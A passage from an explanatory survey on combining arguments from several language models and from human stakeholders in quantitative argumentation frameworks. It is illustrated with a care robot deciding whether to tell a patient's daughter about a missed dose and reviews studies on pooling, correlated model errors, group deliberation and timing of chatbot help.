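A confident starting estimate is hard to overturn, and pooling arguments can make it harder. If GPT-4o mini labels a claim "probably true" (0.75), no attack can overturn it once the supporters' combined strength reaches two thirds. Two supporters labelled "moderately certain" (0.5 each) already combine to 0.75. Pooling gives each side more arguments, so the scorer's starting estimate decides the verdict more often. This is a good reason to start from 0.5 on ethical questions.

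Ng and colleagues also compared pooling with debates between two of the small models, with GPT-4o mini as judge. Pooling with one level of arguments and GPT-4o mini's estimate beat every debate arrangement in six of nine combinations of models and dataset. Debate results depended heavily on the roles: on misconceptions, debates between Llama and Phi ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% accuracy, while pooling reached 81.8%. The debates did best when Llama defended the correct answer, but a designer who doesn't know the correct answer can't assign that role.

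Merging similar arguments lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points on average compared with keeping them all. One possible reason is that duplicates act as votes, and agreement among several models is some evidence that a factual claim is true. But a moral reason doesn't become weightier because three models generate it, so this result gives little reason to keep duplicates in a set of ethical arguments.

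The prompts would also need changing. They tell Llama and Phi to judge whether the claim is true and then write mostly arguments for the side they chose, while they tell Mistral to consider both sides. The number of arguments can then reflect which side each model favors. This may help for factual claims, but for the question of whether to tell the daughter, it would make the set of arguments one-sided by design.

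Finally, pooled trees can lack links between arguments by different models. If one model writes that the father is confused and another that he is competent to refuse treatment, the pooled tree doesn't show either argument as attacking the other. Ng and colleagues had Llama look for such links after pooling. Accuracy on general-knowledge puzzles fell by 0.6 to 2.8 points, and the results on misconceptions were mixed. An ethical pipeline needs these links more, but a small model may not be able to find them reliably.

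### Models that read different evidence

Gorur and colleagues forecast events instead of checking facts, using questions from two forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. Some of their agents rely on what a model learned in training. Others first receive summaries of up to five relevant New York Times or Guardian articles published before the question closed. Each agent builds and scores its own QBAF, and the framework then merges these QBAFs layer by layer.

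Before any pooling, articles supplied as evidence raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on Metaculus questions from 68% to 81%. The gains on Good Judgment Open were less consistent.

Pooling had mixed results. Gorur and colleagues report that pairs often beat at least one of their members, but a pair can do that and still be less accurate than its better member. They give detailed figures for Llama 3 paired with four other models on each set of questions. With one level of arguments, no articles and a neutral start, none of these eight pairs was more accurate than its better member, whether the framework averaged scores or took the maximum. On Metaculus, Llama 3 scored 81% alone but 68% when averaged with Gemma 2, which also scored 68% alone.

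Combining agents with different news sources produced the most significant gains. Trios sometimes improved accuracy further, but even they did not always beat their best member. The two newspapers often led to very similar arguments, which may have limited the benefit.

In an ethical pipeline, a designer can't just use the better model, because there is no answer key to show which one that is. A designer can also give the models different evidence more easily for the care robot than for news forecasts. One model could read the father's medication record, another his conversations with the robot, and a third the professional rules on confidentiality. The first might be the only one to learn that a doctor had told him to stop taking the medication.

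The framework also assumes that no argument attacks a proposal in one QBAF and supports it in another. A consideration that bears on both sides, such as the father's fear of a care home, can break this assumption if one model's output uses it to support a proposal and another's uses it to attack the same proposal. The system should then record both inferences instead of forcing the consideration onto one side.

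### The effect of a shared blind spot

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three models misses a particular consideration in 40% of cases, independently of the others. All three would then miss it in 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases.

Now suppose that in a quarter of cases all three miss it for a common reason, such as similar training data, and that otherwise each misses it 20% of the time independently. Each model still misses it in 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 40% of cases. But all three miss it in 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.2³ = 25.6%, four times as often as before. More models barely help:

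| Number of models | All miss it, independent omissions (%) | All miss it, shared blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 25.0 |

Testing one model at a time can't show whether omissions are independent or come from a shared blind spot, because each model's coverage is the same in both cases. The designer has to check how often pairs of models miss the same consideration. When one model misses a consideration, a second also misses it 40% of the time if omissions are independent, but 70% of the time (28/40) if the models share the blind spot. A reference set of human-written considerations would be enough to estimate this rate.

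### How similar the models are

The available studies measure shared wrong answers and similar wording, which are only indirect evidence that models omit the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided.

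Random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer. Still, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Even if every model had been wrong 70% of the time, independent errors would have produced almost no such questions. Some of the 160 may be very hard or have a wrong answer key.

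A model that scores arguments can make the same errors as the models that generate them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate models got inflated scores because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. A separate scorer, as in MArgE, therefore gives only partial protection against a bad argument that both models would rate highly.

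Open-ended answers are closer to argument writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. For the 25 models they analyse in detail, the average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much one can conclude from these numbers. Using the same embedding model, they found that 20–32% of pairs that express different ideas also have a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than one would infer from the raw numbers.

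Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to. About 80% used a river, and the rest were spread across 36 less common images. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. If moral arguments follow the same pattern, asking 15 models for one argument each would mostly return the same popular point, while asking each for a full list would produce more of the rare ones.

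### When models discuss a dilemma before answering

A designer might let the models discuss the case and pool whatever they agree on. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, by Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), suggests that this can push moral judgments in one direction. They tested GPT-4.1 and five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model rated the moral acceptability of actions from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion in a group of two or three. The groups were told to work towards a shared judgment, and each member gave its final rating privately.

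The shift appeared in personal dilemmas, where someone directly harms one person to benefit others, for example by pushing a person to their death to save five. Groups rated such actions as more acceptable. Across the six models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high for models in groups as for models alone. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that will kill one person and save several.

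The reason for the shift is less clear. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more accepting of harming some people to help others. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial overall, but their results for individual models show no significant increase in impartiality and three significant decreases. Groups probably write much more than a single model before the final rating, so longer deliberation may explain part of the effect.

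Human groups show a similar shift, which need not be an error, since some ethicists would welcome it. But it is a problem for pooling, because the members shift in the same direction and averaging their views doesn't cancel the shift. Discussion could also make the models treat the father's request as easier to override, though that case is milder than the ones tested. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the result may not hold for mixed groups. Even so, it is safer to collect every model's arguments before any discussion, as both MArgE and the Gorur framework do.

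### Developers, personas and repeated samples

Using models from different developers removes only a small part of the overlap between them. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on one leaderboard, and 6.6 points more often on the other. The strongest models overlap most, so a designer may have to choose between better arguments and more varied ones. Models' virtue-ethics scores in *MoReBench* differ widely, which suggests that models can still complement each other on particular kinds of consideration.

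Using personas takes fewer resources than using several models, because one model can play a nurse, the daughter and an advocate for patients' rights. There is little evidence for this approach. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery and to avoid clichés. The responses became much more varied by several embedding measures, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Many responses also became impossible to classify, which makes the count uncertain.

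Prompting a model to argue as a patients' advocate directs it towards different content, rather than just a different style, as a poet persona would. In Jeong and Lee's work, a model raised points as defence lawyer that it had left out as judge, which suggests that such roles can add new content. Designers should count the new considerations that each persona adds, because arguments that are worded differently can repeat the same few reasons.

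Repeated sampling from one model appears to give the least variety. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses per request and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with settings that encourage randomness. A similarity of 0.8 is near the top of the range for responses from different models.

Repetition is also weak evidence that an argument is sound. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller exploratory test, GPT and Claude models also made some of the same confident errors. A pipeline should therefore not score an argument higher because it recurs, whether in one model's samples or across several models.

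None of these methods can recover a fact, such as the doctor's advice, that is missing from both the case description and the models' training data. In such cases, consulting another source of evidence is more useful than consulting another model.

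## Adding arguments supplied by people

In the care-robot case, the best source for the missing fact is a person. The father knows that his doctor told him to stop the medicine, and a nurse would think to ask. A designer can bring people in under three arrangements:

- People write their arguments first, and the model then adds its own.
- The model writes the argument set, and people then correct it.
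- Each affected party contributes arguments, and the system combines them.

Correcting a finished set probably takes the least of people's time, but it depends on their noticing what the model left out.

### What a person can change

In a QBAF, a person can change a score, add an argument or add a link. In the original case, support of 0.8 and attack of 0.6 put the proposal to tell the daughter at 0.6. A nurse who thinks the danger is overstated could lower the supporting argument's score to 0.5, and the proposal would fall to 0.45. She could instead add the medical advice as an objection, which would put the proposal at 0.46, as before.

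She might then link the medical advice so that it also attacks the claim that telling the daughter protects her father's life. The proposal falls to 0.18. But this counts one fact twice. It also means the arguments no longer form a tree, so the guarantee that a correction never moves the verdict the wrong way doesn't hold in every case.

An added argument also needs a score. If the model assigns the score, its bias also affects the arguments people add. If contributors score their own arguments, any one of them can give an objection a score of 1, which no amount of support can outweigh.

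Adding an argument is harder than correcting one because the contributor has to notice what is missing. Vasileiou and colleagues give the example of a recommendation to prescribe a drug, based on the arguments that the symptoms match a condition and that the drug treats it. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, which she can do only because she knows the patient. Her argument attacks the second one and may reverse the recommendation.

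They also propose that each argument point to the passage of source text behind it, which helps people check the existing arguments. A designer could also use these pointers to list the passages that no argument cites. If the father's medical record is among the sources, the doctor's instruction would appear on that list.

### Questions that draw out reasons

Asking people questions can bring out information that isn't written down anywhere. In a dialogue from *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, an assistant offers a user two beach holidays, in Dubai and Miami. She chooses Miami, and when the assistant asks why, she cites reports of unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant could not have inferred this concern from her budget and taste in weather.

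The proposal adds critical questions written for ethical reasoning, such as whether an action violates some other right. If a person puts one right above another, her conclusion doesn't stand until she justifies the ranking. The system is meant to explore the possible positions with her, including ones based on consequences, without trying to persuade her.

The aim is a dialogue that establishes a conclusion if and only if it follows from the participants' combined beliefs. This requires participants to be honest and to raise every point the rules allow. People leave points out because they don't think of them, so the second condition largely assumes away the problem of omission.

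The proposal also doesn't let an incomplete argument defeat another until someone supplies the missing premise. This rule is reasonable for factual allegations, but if the father says only "I don't want her to know", a strict version would give his wish no weight until he explained it. A confused or private person may never explain.

Vasileiou and colleagues envision repeated rounds in which people provide reasons and constraints and the model regenerates the argument framework to fit them. Regeneration can drop arguments that the previous version contained, so the system should show people which ones are missing. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, and how easily people can find mistakes.

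### Jiminy, an adviser with several stakeholders

Jiminy is a proposed component that gives a machine moral advice based on the views of its stakeholders. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and a program builds arguments from those norms and the facts of the situation, without needing a language model.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The law's norms support alerting the police, while the parents' norms support alerting the parents instead. The manufacturer's norms require protecting its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. Only the teenager points out that medical use would not count as illegal, but this argument fails because the home has observed that the use is recreational. Two positions remain, one for calling the police and one against. When legality is ranked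 as the highest value, one method of comparing sets of values favours calling the police and another produces a tie. The designers supply both the ranking and the method, so they still decide the outcome.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a three-stage method for settling conflicts, illustrated with a smart speaker. The speaker collects data and has detected a threat that could kill many people. The user's norms require protecting privacy and reporting grave threats, but in this case the privacy argument defeats the reporting one. The manufacturer's norms require collecting data without permission when there is a threat. The legal norms require the device to comply with the law.

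1. **Compare the arguments.** Jiminy puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one Dung framework. This gives two preferred extensions, one that protects privacy and one that collects the data and reports the threat. The reporting argument returns because the manufacturer's argument attacks the privacy argument that had defeated it. The argument for complying with the law is in neither.
2. **Combine the norms.** An argument can now use norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norms say that registration in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law's say that doing business there requires compliance with the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation. Together they produce an argument against collecting data without permission. Applying the same rules as before to the enlarged framework gives three preferred extensions, so the dilemma remains.
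3. **Give some stakeholders priority.** Jiminy applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in which context. It does this only if the first two stages fail.

The second stage can produce arguments that no contributor had in mind. Suppose the father says his doctor told him to stop the medicine, and the nurses say that stopping on medical advice doesn't count as a missed dose. Together, these statements undermine the claim that he is in danger. A system that only merges finished arguments would not make this connection.

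The third stage leaves the hardest cases to whoever writes the priority rules. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and see them as a second layer that can counter biases in the stakeholders' norms. But the rules can also be biased, and they apply to exactly the cases that the stakeholders' own arguments could not settle.

### Translating a plain-language argument

Few nurses or patients will write formal rules, so a system needs some way to translate what they say. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that uses a language model to do this. The user types a new fact, assumption or rule in plain English. The model proposes a formal version, and a program rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to unknown rules. A second model call looks for mismatches between the request and the proposal, but its notes are only advisory. The user then sees the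 proposal as a sentence and in formal notation, and can refine, cancel or apply it. An argumentation engine recomputes which conclusions to accept, using the grounded semantics, only after the user applies the proposal.

The checks ensure that a proposal is well formed, but a well-formed proposal can still be wrong. Suppose a nurse enters "his doctor told him to stop". The model could reasonably translate this in several ways:

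- As a reason for the opposite conclusion, that the robot should not tell the daughter. In ABDA-NL, such an attack succeeds only if the new argument is at least as strong as the one it attacks.
- As an exception to the rule that missed doses mean danger. This kind of attack always succeeds, whatever the strengths.
- As a bare fact with no rule attached. The fact then appears in the list but affects no conclusion.

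The nurse's sentence could therefore decide the case or have no effect. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may formalise the same request differently, for example by reusing an existing statement or introducing a new one. A new statement can cause an error that is easy to miss. If the set already contains "the father is in danger" and the model adds "the father is safe" as an unrelated statement instead of as its negation, the engine finds no conflict between them.

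User confirmation offers some protection, but the model also writes the plain-English description of any new statement. That description may match what the nurse meant even if the formal rule does something else. The second model call checks for such contradictions but may miss them. Users can also check which conclusions change. If the nurse expected her point to count against telling the daughter and no conclusion changed, the translation is a likely reason.

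Bowers and colleagues admit a model to the public service only if it passes every test case in every repetition. But their paper describes a demonstration without a user study, so it doesn't show how often people catch a bad translation. The longest built-in scenario, a legal dispute over a baseball, has 38 rules and yields 77 arguments. Someone adding to a set that large may struggle to predict what the new rule should change.

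### Asking people before or after the model

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested how the timing of a model's help affects the arguments people produce. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to address water contamination it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and write an essay justifying their decision. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, loaded with all the documents, during the first third of that time, the final third, all of it, or none of it.

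The researchers had a list of the valid arguments that the documents support, and a model counted how many of them each essay contained. Its decisions on individual arguments matched a human grader's 94.7% of the time. The researchers measured myside bias, the tendency to argue mainly for one's own side, as the absolute difference between the number of valid arguments for the offer and the number against it.

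The table shows the averages for participants who had 30 minutes. If every valid argument counts as either for or against, the first two figures also imply how many arguments people gave for the side they argued less:

| Access to the model | Valid arguments | Myside bias | Arguments for the other side (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.4 |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 0.5 |
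| Final third | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.9 |
| None | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.4 |

Late access significantly reduced myside bias compared with no access, while people gave about the same number of arguments. Continuous access also reduced it, but Zhi and colleagues attribute this to shorter lists of arguments rather than more balanced ones. The calculated column is consistent with that explanation. It also shows that people remained one-sided, since even the late-access group averaged fewer than one argument for the other side.

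People working alone, without the model, became more one-sided with more time. Their average myside bias was 2.49 after 10 minutes and 4.41 after 30. Arguments for the main side rose from about 2.8 to 4.8, while arguments for the other side rose only from 0.3 to 0.4. Giving people longer to think is therefore not a reliable way to get a balanced list.

Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, 15 reduced their myside bias during the final third. Eight who had argued only against the offer added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favour, and these also appeared in the chatbot's answers. One of them drafted an essay, asked the chatbot whether to accept, and then added the financial benefits from its list of pros and cons. The other 33 people did not become more balanced. Those with late access most often used the chatbot for confidence and reassurance.

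People who had the chatbot from the start gave more arguments that also appeared in its answers. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 barely increased the number of arguments they gave that were absent from its answers (by 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access). The increase was 1.80 for people with late access and 2.10 for those with no access.

For an argument pipeline, this second result may matter more than the reduction in myside bias. The model already writes arguments for both sides, so people help most by adding points it missed. It is probably best to ask people for arguments first, then show them the model's arguments and ask again, keeping everything from both rounds. This order also lets a designer see which arguments people produced without the model's influence.

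The evidence for this order is still indirect. Participants wrote essays defending a decision, and asking them to list considerations on both sides might have produced more balance. The experiment used only one scenario and supplied all the relevant documents, so it doesn't test whether people recall facts from their own lives. Under the 30-minute limit, essscores were lower for early and continuous access, but no difference between any pair of groups was statistically significant.

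### Who contributes, and how much

The people who contribute may not be the ones a decision affects. Consulting the daughter about whether to tell her would reveal the secret. The father may be too confused to take part, or may not want to discuss his health with a panel. Others would then have to speak for them, such as patients and relatives whom the designer consults in advance. They could say what people in that position usually care about, but they wouldn't know what the doctor told this patient.

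The Jiminy papers argue for including stakeholders but don't recruit any. The researchers themselves wrote the norms in the examples. In the smart-home case, the family is represented by three norms from the parents and one point from the child, so even when a group is included, its members can have a very unequal say.

The role people argue from also matters. Liao and colleagues cite work on self-driving cars in which people, as pedestrians, preferred cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, yet didn't want to buy one. A woman might likewise argue for disclosure as a daughter but for confidentiality when she imagines being the patient. Asking her to argue from both roles would take little extra time and might reduce one-sidedness.

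Contributors may also add arguments to get the outcome they want. Suppose the medical advice is in the set, so support is 0.8, attack is 0.88 and the robot stays silent. The daughter's brother wants her to know and adds two minor points in favour, each scored 0.3. Support rises to 1 − 0.2 · 0.7² = 0.902, which is higher than attack, so the robot tells her. Merging duplicates doesn't prevent this if the points are distinct.

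A Dung framework is less vulnerable to repetition, because copies of an argument with the same attackers and targets have the same status as the original. But one unanswered attack can be enough to reject a proposal, so a contributor can submit many different objections and leave the other side to answer them all.

A designer could limit how much each contributor's arguments can add to a side, and have someone else score them. The limit also has a drawback, because the person with the strongest interest may know the most about the case. Recording who contributed each argument is a milder safeguard. It lets a reviewer remove the brother's points, recompute the verdict and see whether it depended on him. These calculations show what the formulas allow, but don't measure how often real contributors would try it.

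### When there is no time to ask

Liao and colleagues accept that stakeholders can't be available whenever a device has to decide, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the same reason for representing their views in advance. Stakeholders then have to foresee the situations that will need moral judgment. Designers can amend the norms afterwards, but too late for the first unforeseen case.

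A care robot has an easier problem than a self-driving car, because it may have hours to decide whether to tell a patient's daughter that he missed a dose. But a company with thousands of robots couldn't convene a panel for every missed dose. Instead, it could have people write questions for each type of case, such as "Did a doctor tell him to stop taking it?", and the robot or a nurse could find the answer each time. Such questions apply to new cases better than finished arguments do, but they cover only the types of case that someone thought of.

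When people are available but rushed, they should probably see the model's arguments before listing their own. With only 10 minutes, Zhi and colleagues' participants scored best when they had the model from the start (3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access) and worst with late access (1.86). In the late-access group, 38% made little or no use of the model. A nurse with two minutes between patients may therefore contribute more by checking the model's arguments for an error than by writing her own first, although she is then less likely to add something the model missed. For decisions that can wait, the robot could postpone disclosure until she has time to do both.
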